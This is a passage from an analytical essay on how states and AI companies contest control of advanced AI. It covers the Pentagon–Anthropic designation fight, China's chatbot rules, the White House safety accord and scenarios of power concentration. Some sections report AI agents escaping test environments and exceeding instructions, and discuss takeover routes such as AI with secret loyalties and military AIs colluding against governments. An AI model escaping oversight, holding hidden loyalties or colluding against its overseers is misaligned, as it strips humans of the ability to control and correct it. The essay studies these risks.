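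The Pentagon had issued two designations under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief, so the company had to challenge them in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one on 26 March. In Washington, the appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the other, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" in the meantime (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)).

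Anthropic won again in California in August (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The court found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). The government replied that the ruling did not affect the other designation, because the two were separate actions under separate laws (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026).

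On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld that other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a security risk in the Pentagon's systems or its contractors'. It accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was part of the danger. A company that trains and updates a model can change what it does, and the customer may not notice in time. But this risk exists with every company that supplies one, including those that accept the Pentagon's terms.

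On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress had required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The ruling still stood in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

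The Pentagon's concern was reasonable, because few people would want a company to be able to switch off an army's software during a war, and voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's board. That concern would justify buying a different model or insisting on a version that the supplier cannot alter. It is harder to see why it would justify a label that also affects other companies' work for the department. The 180 days may mean that officials did not expect sabotage at any moment, or only that software in military systems takes a long time to replace.

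In May the administration was considering going further, with a 16-page executive order that would forbid companies to "interfere" with the government's use of AI models, according to AI Law Wiki (2026), which cites Politico. Such an order would have applied to companies generally, not only to the one supplier already in dispute with the government.

### What China's rules control

The Chinese government's interim rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Services offered to the public must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system. Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

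A technical standard from February 2024 turned these rules into tests with pass marks. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, the first group of which concerns political values. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of 1,000 questions drawn from the bank. It must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The last requirement stops a developer from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss China at all.

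The government also made concessions to its own industry. A draft from April 2023 would have required all generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. The final rules kept the political requirements almost unchanged, but they require only effective measures to improve accuracy, and they exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public.

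Chinese officials also talk about AI "loss of control", a phrase that Western researchers use for AI systems that escape human direction. Julian Gewirtz, a historian of China who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, argues that Chinese officials also use it to mean the Communist Party losing political control. If he is right, American and Chinese negotiators could agree on a text about loss of control while having different dangers in mind.

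The Chinese Communist Party seems to worry about both political content and loss of human control over AI. A Chinese standards committee's September 2024 governance framework warned that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. But the February 2024 standard set pass marks for political content and included no comparable test for a model that escapes its operators. This may reflect priorities, or it may be that nobody knew how to write a reliable test for escape. Anthropic had the same difficulty with its own thresholds.

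### Facial recognition and protest

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman asked whether Chinese authorities buy facial recognition to control unrest, whether it works, and how the purchases affect the companies that sell it. They combined 9,267 reports of unrest between 2014 and 2020, from a global database of news events, with records of nearly three million government contracts.

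Local governments bought more facial recognition, and more of the high-resolution cameras it needs, in the quarter after unrest in their area. This alone doesn't prove that unrest caused the purchases, since a fast-growing city might have more of both. To test for causation, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects how much people protest but isn't affected by local police budgets.

Beraja and colleagues used the weather again to test whether the technology suppressed protest. Weather that usually brings people onto the streets produced less unrest in places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition. They acknowledge that this evidence is indirect. It also relies on news reports, so the result could reflect governments getting better at hiding protests rather than preventing them.

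Companies that won these contracts produced about 49% more software products over the next two years. Some of these products were for commercial customers, and the companies also became more likely to export. One likely reason is that police contracts give a company access to huge numbers of images, which it can use to improve products for other buyers. Companies without contracts suffered no detectable harm. Repression and innovation therefore supported each other, contrary to the common belief that autocracies must hold back advanced technology to stay in power.

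In the simplified model, this is a case where adoption makes the ruler safer. If office is worth 100 with or without the technology, and adopting it cuts the chance of losing office from 5% to 2%, the expected value of office rises from 95 to 98. The ruler gains even without an economic benefit, although China's government appears to have had one.

Governments elsewhere want the same tools. In a later study of trade in AI, Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. American exports did not show this pattern.

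### The White House accord

The US government began examining new models before it turned to voluntary promises. In May 2026, the Commerce Department signed agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from an approach without guardrails.

On 21 May, Trump was due to sign an order on early government access to AI models, but he cancelled the event because he disliked the text. He told reporters he didn't want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China (Fortune, 2026). The version he signed on 2 June is voluntary and asks companies to give the government up to 30 days of early access instead of 90. Politico called the change "the AI industry's latest victory" (quoted in Semafor, *Trump signs AI order after delay*, 2026).

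By August the White House had finished a framework for testing the models but planned to share the details only with a select group of companies (Forlini, 2026). Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, an AI oversight bill, argued that the work belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026).

Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments. On 29 September Trump met AI executives at the White House and signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. According to the text quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company undertakes to have:

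- internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and stop them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment;
- an independent committee of its board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The outside auditor is the strongest of these, but each company arranges its own. The auditor reports to the company's board, and the accord doesn't legally require any of this (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). An auditor who found a serious fault could therefore do little if the board disagreed, except resign or go to the press. The signatories accepted that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

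Trump called the accord "morally binding", praised the companies' "self-policing", and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the whole effort. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before. Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

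The accord could still be useful. A board committee that has received a written warning cannot easily claim later that it didn't know, and a future Congress could write the four steps into law. But the accord shows a government treating a threat very differently from the way the Pentagon treated Anthropic.

### Fast against rivals, slow elsewhere

These cases suggest that states act quickly against anyone who limits their power, welcome AI that adds to it, and do much less about gradual changes.

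| What AI was doing | Government's response | How soon | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier limited the US military's use of its model | Excluded the supplier | Within a week of refusal | Yes |
| Chatbots could spread criticism of China's rulers | Set limits on content | Under nine months after ChatGPT | Yes |
| Facial recognition could help Chinese police control unrest | Bought more of it | The quarter after unrest | Not applicable |
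| AI agents broke out of company tests | White House accord | At least two months after OpenAI's first disclosure | No |
| AI took over US officials' routine work | Encouraged it | Still continuing | No limit set |

Part of this has a more innocent explanation. A government can easily act against Anthropic because it is a single, identifiable company with a contract. But when officials gradually come to rely on a system's recommendations, nobody in particular is responsible, so there is no one to sanction and no obvious time to act. Legislatures were slow to deal with many gradual problems long before AI.

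The escapes help separate the two explanations because they were sudden, public and easy to trace to particular companies. In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. If only visibility mattered, the White House would probably have responded as firmly as the Pentagon had in March. It relied on promises instead, which fits better with the government objecting more to a company's defiance than to its carelessness.

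Rivalry with China probably explains more of the difference than the government's concern for its own position does. Trump gave it as his reason for delaying the May order. On the day of the accord he said that there would be no second place in the race with China and that he would "never stifle" the technology. In the formal model of rulers, foreign threats discourage blocking, and here the threat seems to have discouraged precautions as well. An administration mostly concerned with keeping its lead has little reason to slow companies down and good reason to punish one that withholds its best technology from the army.

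Europe does not fit the pattern well. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, except in cases such as searches for missing people and responses to terrorist threats. EU states thereby gave up a tool that would strengthen them. But the act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so they kept their freedom where they valued it most. San Francisco barred its own police from using facial recognition in 2019, although its voters relaxed other limits on police surveillance five years later. Both places have strong courts and elections, which suggests that the pattern depends on who can hold a government to account.

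Rulers have even less reason to object when AI makes them less dependent on citizens, as in Carvalho's scenario. Kulveit and colleagues treat this reduced dependence as one of the main routes to gradual disempowerment. Chinese purchases of facial recognition are a small example, because a government that can prevent a protest has less need to satisfy the people who would have joined it. The evidence doesn't establish that governments seek this independence, since they may just be buying useful tools one at a time.

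### Officials and the automation of their own work

Senior officials often promote AI that does their subordinates' work. The head of the IRS wants an "AI-first" agency. On the morning of the accord, Trump unveiled America.gov, a chatbot that helps people deal with the federal government. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said people might soon use it to apply for a first passport without visiting an office. This could save applicants a lot of trouble, and neither Trump's job nor Rubio's depends on processing passport applications in person.

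Albania appeared to go further. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister and said it would take charge of awarding public contracts, to free them from corruption. This looks like stewardship, because politicians who give up the power to award contracts lose a traditional source of favours, but it may move control from the officials who sign contracts to those who build and run the software. In December prosecutors had the head of the agency that developed Diella placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders.

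Officials seem much less enthusiastic about AI that examines their own conduct. In 2019 the South China Morning Post described Zero Trust, a Chinese system that compared government databases to find signs of corruption, such as unusual property transfers. It had caught 8,721 officials since 2012, yet only about 30 counties and cities had tried it, and several had switched it off. People involved with the project suspected this was because officials disliked it. Other possible reasons were that the system could not explain its findings well and that the legal basis for searching so many databases was doubtful.

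If the suspicion was correct, an AI system that would have strengthened the central government failed because local officials had to agree to install it. National leaders gain from a system that watches their subordinates, but those subordinates may be the only people who can make it work. This dependence gives a government some protection against its own leaders, which would weaken if AI could run the system without the subordinates.

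### When protecting the state protects the public

A loss of human control over AI would harm both a government and its citizens. But their interests can differ when AI threatens the government's freedom of action, because citizens sometimes benefit from limits on that freedom.

In the Pentagon case, Americans have an interest both in an army that no supplier can disable and in not living under mass surveillance. Anthropic's contract protected the second interest at some risk to the first, and a contract allowing "any lawful use" does the reverse. A statute would be a better place for a ban on surveillance, because it would bind every supplier and voters could change it. Until Congress passes one, a supplier's refusal may be the only limit that works, and the designation means that the next supplier to refuse has more to lose.

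In China, the same test that protects the party also gives users some protection, because the 31 risks include discrimination and breaches of privacy. But a chatbot barred from embarrassing officials might fail to warn people about an epidemic or a dangerous factory. A party that treats bad news as a threat would also be slow to learn that its own AI systems had gone wrong.

An outside check is the most practical way to tell these cases apart. The Pentagon had to give its reasons to judges, one of whom rejected them, and Anthropic could publish its reply. The White House framework for testing models has no such check as long as it remains secret, even if its contents are excellent. Citizens cannot tell whether the tests cover dangers to the public or only to the government.

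During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, one small area where the interests of both states and both publics coincide. A few days later Trump said that he had not wanted to do anything much with China, "because we're leading". The channel takes no power from either government, so the agreement is weak evidence that either would accept a limit on its own AI.

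## Scenarios and expert estimates of who would keep control of advanced AI

Predictions differ widely about who would control AI that could replace governments and companies. Some researchers expect existing institutions to survive but stop serving people. Others expect a state, a company or a handful of leaders to take over. A few people would like AI to be in charge.

### Institutions that no longer need people

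Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can prosper while they cease to serve anyone. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. States and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because states and markets cannot function without people's work and thought.
2. AI will do most of that work better and more cheaply.
3. Competition will push organisations to replace people with AI, and those that refuse will lose out to those that don't.
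4. Change in one area makes change in the others harder to resist. For example, a company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend some of the money on influencing laws and public opinion.
5. People could therefore lose their influence over the economy and the state for good, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

Suppose a government collects 100 in tax, of which 80 depends on citizens' work. A general strike would cost it 80% of its revenue, so it has to keep most people fairly content. If AI raises the total to 300 and the part that depends on citizens' work falls to 15, the same strike would cost only 5%. The government and its tax agency would both be richer, but neither would have much reason to care what citizens wanted.

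People could lose influence and still live comfortably. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people get richer, perhaps through shares or a basic income, while less and less of the economy responds to what they want. In absolute disempowerment, by contrast, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities. Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, described a political version of comfortable disempowerment in an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In her scenario, voters elect whoever offers them the most and are happy because they are getting rich, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment behind the scenes.

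Human expertise may disappear before AI can replace it. A tax agency that expects AI to audit returns in five years has little reason to train auditors now. By then it may have nobody who can check the AI's work, and it would have to rely on the AI even if it performs worse than expected.

Oil states offer a partial test of the claim that governments serve their citizens because they need them. Several governments funded mostly by oil do ignore their citizens. Norway, however, has earned large oil revenues since the 1970s and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong courts and elections before the money arrived. Other democracies might keep control of AI if they write the rules while voters still have leverage. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst systems of the past relied on people, and Norway still needed its citizens to run the oil industry and staff the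 police.

The claim about competition is more doubtful for governments than for companies. No competitor can take a tax agency's customers, and US agencies have ended mostly because of who controlled the government. A state that kept human staff would fall behind only as fast as other states could exploit its weakness.

### Too much state power or too little

Bullock and colleagues start from Acemoglu and Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which the state is strong enough to enforce the law and society is strong enough to restrain the state. AGI could strengthen both the state and private groups. If it strengthened one much more than the other, it would push a country out of the corridor, towards either despotism or a state too weak to enforce the law.

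They expect AGI to change agencies from the inside by taking over decisions now left to officials' discretion. A tax inspector, for example, can go easy on a taxpayer who made an honest mistake. Once a system decides every case, that discretion passes to whoever designs it, and the agency reorganises around the system. AGI would also change how voters make their wishes known to the government.

This argument is hard to disprove because it allows for movement in either direction. It would be more useful if it predicted which way a given country would go, but the evidence on that is mixed.

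Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, summarises an article he wrote with the security expert Bruce Schneier. Dictators need police officers, censors and bureaucrats, but the most capable subordinates are also the best placed to overthrow them. Dictators have therefore tended to choose loyal subordinates over able ones, and so have governed badly. AI could help dictators watch their subordinates more closely or replace them.

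On the other side, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) accepts that AI gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency, but finds that it also helps activists organise and makes corruption much harder to hide. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, adds that citizens could use AI agents to compare politicians' claims with the evidence and their past statements.

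These tools help citizens only if citizens can get them. A government that controls the strongest models can use them against activists and deny activists access. Its own officials could still stall, as China's local officials may have done with Zero Trust, so replacing those officials with AI may matter more than better surveillance of the public.

### Sabotage as a brake on the race

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states' fear for their own survival could restrain the race for advanced AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They reason that:

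- A state with a large enough lead in AI could overcome its rivals' defences, possibly including their nuclear forces.
- Rivals would therefore treat a bid for such a lead as a threat to their existence.
- They could stop it, because hackers can attack an AI project's computers and missiles can reach its data centres.
- Each state expects this, so none will try to dominate the others.

They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state sabotages its rival because it would be worse off if it didn't, so, unlike the Baruch Plan, this does not require either side to trust the other's promises. Jim Shinn argues in *A Cold War Blueprint for the AI Age* that deterrence can be the starting point for cooperation between the United States and China.

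The main difficulty is that a government cannot easily tell how close its rival is to a decisive lead. Suppose that a dominant rival would do a state 100 units of harm, and that sabotaging the rival's project would do the state 30, including any retaliation. If sabotage always works, the state should use it once it thinks the rival has more than a 30% chance of becoming dominant. If sabotage works only half the time, the threshold is 60%. The state will wait too long if it underestimates a real danger, and may start a war over a harmless project if it overestimates the danger. Sabotage may also only delay the project, because researchers would still know their methods after a data centre was destroyed.

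Even if deterrence works, it protects states from each other but does not protect citizens from their own government. Two states could also race just below the point where either would attack, and still build AI that neither can control.

### Whether a company could overpower its government

Companies might also seek this kind of dominance, or come close to it by accident. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. If AI greatly accelerates AI research, the same few months will produce a much larger gap in capability. If research ran 20 times faster than normal, a three-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace.

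Cotra then argues that people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI, just as software developers already need it to find and fix flaws fast enough. If the leading company's AI were far better than any other, nothing else would be good enough to defend against it, so the police and the armed forces would depend on that one company. If the company had trained its AI to obey the chief executive, the government would in effect be relying on double agents. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

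All of this could happen with AI still under human control. Cotra adds that if alignment also failed, the AI systems running the American and Chinese armed forces might cooperate against both governments.

Officials could exploit the same dependence. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three risk factors: AI workers loyal to an institution's leaders, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable systems. A president with all three would no longer need soldiers or civil servants to cooperate, so the threat to the institution would come from its own leader.

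One objection to Cotra's argument is that companies operate on some government's territory, so that government can cut off their electricity, seize their computers and arrest their executives. The commenter Linch replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering the state. Nationalisation would keep the state in charge, but it could give a president the power that Cotra does not want a chief executive to have.

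Cotra acknowledges that her conclusion depends on how quickly the leading company pulls ahead. If it took years, a government would have many chances to intervene, and other companies might catch up. If it took weeks, officials might not understand what had happened until they already needed the company's help. Keeping several companies level would avoid a single winner, but Cotra thinks this would be hard to arrange and would leave them less time to make their AI safe. She is more interested in rules on who can buy the models and whom the models obey.

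### The Forethought estimates

In November 2026, a researcher writing as nonplus (2026) estimated the probabilities of these routes in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post for Forethought. The post gives a probability of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. This assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century and that people solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend.

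Most of this risk involves presidents, prime ministers or dictators. Nonplus considers the two most likely routes to be an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and a democracy's leader allying with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only company leaders add up to about 8%. Nonplus puts them this low mainly because a company's own government could notice the company gaining power and step in.

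These figures are almost entirely judgement. Nonplus combined gut estimates of the probabilities with the results of a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a route into steps can expose a mistake in the reasoning, but it adds no new evidence, and small errors in the steps compound. If a route needs three things to happen, each with a 43% chance once the earlier ones have happened, its overall probability is about 8%. If each chance were 53%, the total would be about 15%, and at 33% it would be under 4%. Nonplus says the ranges around the estimates are wide.

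The 23% assumes that superintelligence arrives and alignment succeeds, so the overall probability is lower. Someone who gives superintelligence an 80% chance of arriving this century and alignment a 50% chance of succeeding would put it at about 9%. That figure does not include the separate risk that alignment fails and no human is in control. A ruling party of a few hundred would not count either, because the cut-off is 25 people.

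Few people have enough experience with this problem to check such estimates. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* counts a few dozen people working to reduce this risk. Davidson and colleagues also published through Forethought, so any agreement between them and nonplus is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected researchers would be.

The 8% estimate depends heavily on governments being able and willing to stop a company. Suppose it is based on governments stopping four out of five attempts. If they stopped only three, twice as many attempts would succeed, and the estimate would rise to about 16%.

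The US government's conduct in 2026 is mixed evidence of whether it would resist an AI company gaining power. It punished Anthropic for defying the Pentagon, but it also turned the companies' self-regulation into state policy, as Görgen objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026). A company that became very powerful while staying on good terms with the president might meet little resistance. That would resemble an alliance between a company and a head of government, which nonplus considers one of the two largest risks.

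### The case for handing control to AI

The arguments so far assume that whoever has control wants to keep it. Some people think humanity should hand control of its future to AI, and others expect this to happen whether or not it should. Parekh (2026) calls both views "handoverism" in *AI: ‘Handoverism’. Who Decides?*.

The case for handing control to a well-aligned AI is that it would make better decisions than human leaders. If only the quality of decisions matters, not who makes them, a leader who held on to power after such an AI existed would be harming the public. Handing over control would then be stewardship, and officials who resisted would be protecting only themselves.

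Parekh describes three versions from the writer Scott Alexander's essay *Against Against Handover*. In one, an aligned AI, "President Claude", wins an election. In another, people ask a godlike AI to arrange the world as it sees fit. In the "Parliament of Angels", everyone has an AI representative that votes as they would if they had thousands of hours to study each issue. The versions differ greatly in what people could do after a mistake. Voters might remove an AI president at the next election, and people in the parliament version remain in charge of their representatives, but nobody could dismiss a godlike AI.

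Some supporters may also value AI for its own sake. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks warns that utilitarians at AI companies, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, has grown too close to AI companies and too open to a handover.

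Leaders with these views would behave differently from the ruler in the simplified model, who gets nothing after losing office and values blocking at 95. A leader who valued rule by AI at more than 95 would adopt it without a pension, even if they were certain to lose office. Self-interest would not prevent such a leader from making a reckless handover.

The case for handover depends most on the AI being "well-aligned". Nobody can yet check reliably whether an AI that behaves well under supervision would keep doing so once it had power, and by then it might be too late to correct an error. Someone also has to train the AI and declare it fit to rule. Parekh thinks that, at least for the next decade, control is more likely to pass to a few people at the leading AI companies and in the governments they ask to regulate them. In September he compared essays by the leaders of AI companies and found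 that 12 of the 14 voices assumed in some form that a handful of people would decide.

According to Parekh, the investor Bill Gurley called in November 2026 for founders and regulators to say publicly whether they favour handing control to AI. Their answers could be valuable because founders who want to rule with AI might run their companies for years in much the same way as those who want AI itself to rule.

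### Visibility, speed and stopping alone

The arguments differ mainly on whether institutions would see the threat, how fast it would arrive, and whether anyone could stop it alone.

| Argument | Would institutions see the threat? | How fast? | Could anyone stop it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Only in part, because growth hides it | Slowly | No, since those who hold back lose out |
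| Deterrence by sabotage | Yes, if rivals can judge each other's progress | Slowly enough for an attack | Yes, a rival state |
| Cotra's leading company | Perhaps too late | Possibly within months | The government, if it acts early |
| Forethought's company-only routes | Usually | Usually slowly enough to respond | Yes, the company's own government |
| Voluntary handover | Yes, if leaders are open about it | At any speed | Perhaps, if someone can overrule the leader |

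Advanced AI has become harder for outsiders to observe as OpenAI and Anthropic have built internal models far stronger than the ones they sell. The loss figures they published in late 2026 give outsiders some idea of how capable their models are, but not of whose instructions the models follow. Gradual disempowerment is hard to see because no single event looks like a threat, even though its causes are mostly public, such as companies buying software and governments taxing those companies.

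Speed affects which institutions can respond. CFG, a European think tank, sorts its five scenarios by whether automated research drives rapid progress and by whether one actor or several lead. It gives each scenario two endings, so in its view neither the speed of progress nor the number of leading actors determines the outcome.

Rapid progress would still favour heads of government over legislatures. The European Union passed its AI Act about three years after first proposing it. If AI research ran at ten times its normal speed, 30 years' worth of progress would happen in that time. The Pentagon, by contrast, took only days to move against Anthropic. If legislatures and courts cannot keep up, heads of government will make the decisions, and nonplus also places most of the risk with them.

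The disagreement about whether one state could stop AI alone is partly about what it would be trying to stop. A state might be able to destroy a rival's largest AI project, but it could not sabotage every foreign company that replaces its staff with AI. It could refuse to use AI itself, at a cost that depends on how fast other countries grow. If its economy grew by 2% a year and an equally large rival's grew by 10%, the rival's would be about twice as large after ten years and nearly ten times as large after thirty, so the first country would have some time to reverse its decision. If AI raised the rival's growth to 30%, the rival's economy would be eleven times as large after ten years.

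## Rules that close an institution or let outsiders overrule it

Rules can close an institution on a fixed date, or let outsiders dismiss its leaders, even if it is unwilling to step aside. American states have set closing dates for their agencies since the 1970s, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have given a separate body the power to choose directors. How well such rules work depends mostly on who can change them and on what happens when somebody powerful wants the institution to continue unchanged.

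### Sunset laws

A sunset law ends an agency on a set date unless legislators vote to renew it. The agency's officials can argue for renewal, but they don't make the decision. According to *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Colorado passed one of the first comprehensive sunset laws in 1976, and its supporters expected regular reviews to eliminate agencies that could not show their value. By 2014 only three states had never had a sunset law, but five had repealed theirs, and research on whether the laws work had produced mixed results.

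Texas has kept its sunset law since 1977 and publishes detailed figures. The Sunset Advisory Commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, reviews each agency, typically every 12 years (*Sunset in Texas*, 2025). The agency first evaluates itself. The commission's staff then investigate, take confidential comments from the public and publish recommendations, and the commission holds a hearing and votes. The Legislature makes the final decision, and if it passes no bill to renew the agency, the agency has up to a year to wind up its business.

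By September 2025, the commission had reviewed 603 agencies and programmes. The Legislature had abolished 42 of them (7%) and consolidated another 54 (9%). Three older commission summaries, *Final Report to the 66th Legislature*, *Analysis of Sunset Legislation* (1989) and *Summary of Sunset Legislation 77th Legislature* (2001), suggest that renewal became more common over time. The table leaves out agencies that the reviews could not abolish.

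| Review round | Agencies | Renewed | Abolished outright | Abolished, with work moved elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 and 1981 | 54 | 36 (67%) | 10 | 8 |
| 1989 | 27 | 22 (81%) | 3 | 2 |
| 2001 | 21 | 19 (90%) | 1 | 1 |

The earliest rounds mainly covered boards that license professions, which may have been easier to close than large departments. The least useful agencies may also have been closed first, or agencies may have learned how to get through reviews. The counts fit all of these explanations.

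If every Texas agency came up for review once in 12 years, a 16% chance of abolition or consolidation each time would amount to about 1.4% a year. The federal agencies Lewis studied, most of which had no expiry date, ended at a rate of 3.8% a year. The comparison is rough because the Texas figures omit agencies that ended outside a review, and Lewis did not count an agency as ended if a larger one absorbed it whole. But it gives no sign that a sunset law makes agencies end more often than ordinary politics does.

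In the most recent closure, the Texas Legislature let the state's Lottery Commission expire in 2025, after a scandal over a group that had bought almost every combination of numbers. But it moved the lottery itself to the state's licensing department and set the lottery to expire in 2029. As in Carpenter and Lewis's federal data, ending the agency was easier than ending its function.

An expiry date can also give politicians leverage in an unrelated dispute. In 2017 the Texas legislature adjourned without renewing the state's Medical Board, which licenses doctors, after the lieutenant governor held back a renewal bill to force a special session on other matters. Legislators renewed the board and four smaller agencies that summer.

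A rule that closes an agency when legislators do nothing gives power to anyone who can stop them from acting. The rule is useful when an obsolete agency has powerful supporters. But if the agency regulated dangerous AI, a company could get rid of it just by stalling one bill in one chamber. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, which wants smaller government, has the opposite complaint, that interest groups use renewal bills to expand government because those bills must pass.

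AI can also change a lot in the twelve years between sunset reviews. Texas reviewed its Department of Information Resources, which handles technology for other public bodies, in 2025 and will not review it again until 2037 under the current schedule. Legislators can change that date in any session, but they would first have to notice the problem themselves, and a sunset date is meant to force a review even if they don't. In its standard questions, the commission now asks whether an agency uses AI and how the agency oversees it, but it does not ask outright whether AI could do the agency's job.

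### Bodies created to close

Some public bodies have a closing date because their work will run out. Congress created the Resolution Trust Corporation in 1989 to clean up after the failure of hundreds of savings banks. It dealt with 747 of them, with combined assets of nearly $400 billion. The original law required it to close by the end of 1996, but Congress moved the deadline forward by a year, and the corporation closed on 31 December 1995. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the permanent agency that insures bank deposits, took over what was left.

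Closing the corporation was unusually easy. Its main task was to sell a stock of assets, which shrank as it sold them, and it had no control over how many banks failed. Many of its staff had come from the deposit insurer and could go back there. The larger problem was keeping it running until it finished. Between April 1992 and December 1993, Congress gave it no new money to cover losses. This slowed its work and probably raised the final cost.

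The United Nations had more trouble ending its criminal tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, which the Security Council set up in 1993 and 1994. In 2003 the Council called on both to finish by 2010. The Rwanda tribunal closed in 2015 and the Yugoslav one in 2017.

There was a good reason for much of the two tribunals' delay in closing, though it could look like self-preservation. Ratko Mladić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb army, remained in hiding until 2011. If the Yugoslav tribunal had closed on schedule, he could have escaped its judgment by hiding until then. The staff also did not behave as if they expected to keep their jobs. The tribunals' presidents repeatedly told the Council that experienced people were leaving for more secure posts, which slowed the remaining trials.

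The Council also saw that some of the work would outlast the tribunals, so in 2010 it created a smaller body, the International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals, to hear remaining appeals, try the last fugitives, protect witnesses and supervise prison sentences. The Mechanism started work in 2012 with an initial term of four years. After that it continues for two years at a time unless the Council decides otherwise, which reverses the Texas default. Any permanent member of the Council could in principle keep it open by vetoing a decision to close it. The Council wanted the Mechanism to be small and temporary, but was still extending its work in June 2024.

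A tax agency that handed its work to an AI system might need a residual body too, with a small staff to hear appeals, keep the records and stay skilled enough to take the work back if the system failed. This body would cost far less than the old agency, and officials might resist a handover less if some of them could move there. But its staff would have a reason to exaggerate the system's faults, so somebody else should decide when the body can shrink.

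### The OpenAI board and Sam Altman

The staff of an AI company can take their work to another company, an option that agencies lack when they lose a vote in the legislature. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as CEO, most of the company's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned.

In November 2023, a nonprofit board controlled all of OpenAI. Its directors owed their duty to the company's mission, not to its investors, and they could dismiss the chief executive at any time. On 17 November they dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Four days later he was returning, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

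An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns. The episode is therefore a poor guide to whether directors would stop a dangerous model, but a much better one to whether they could keep a decision from being overturned.

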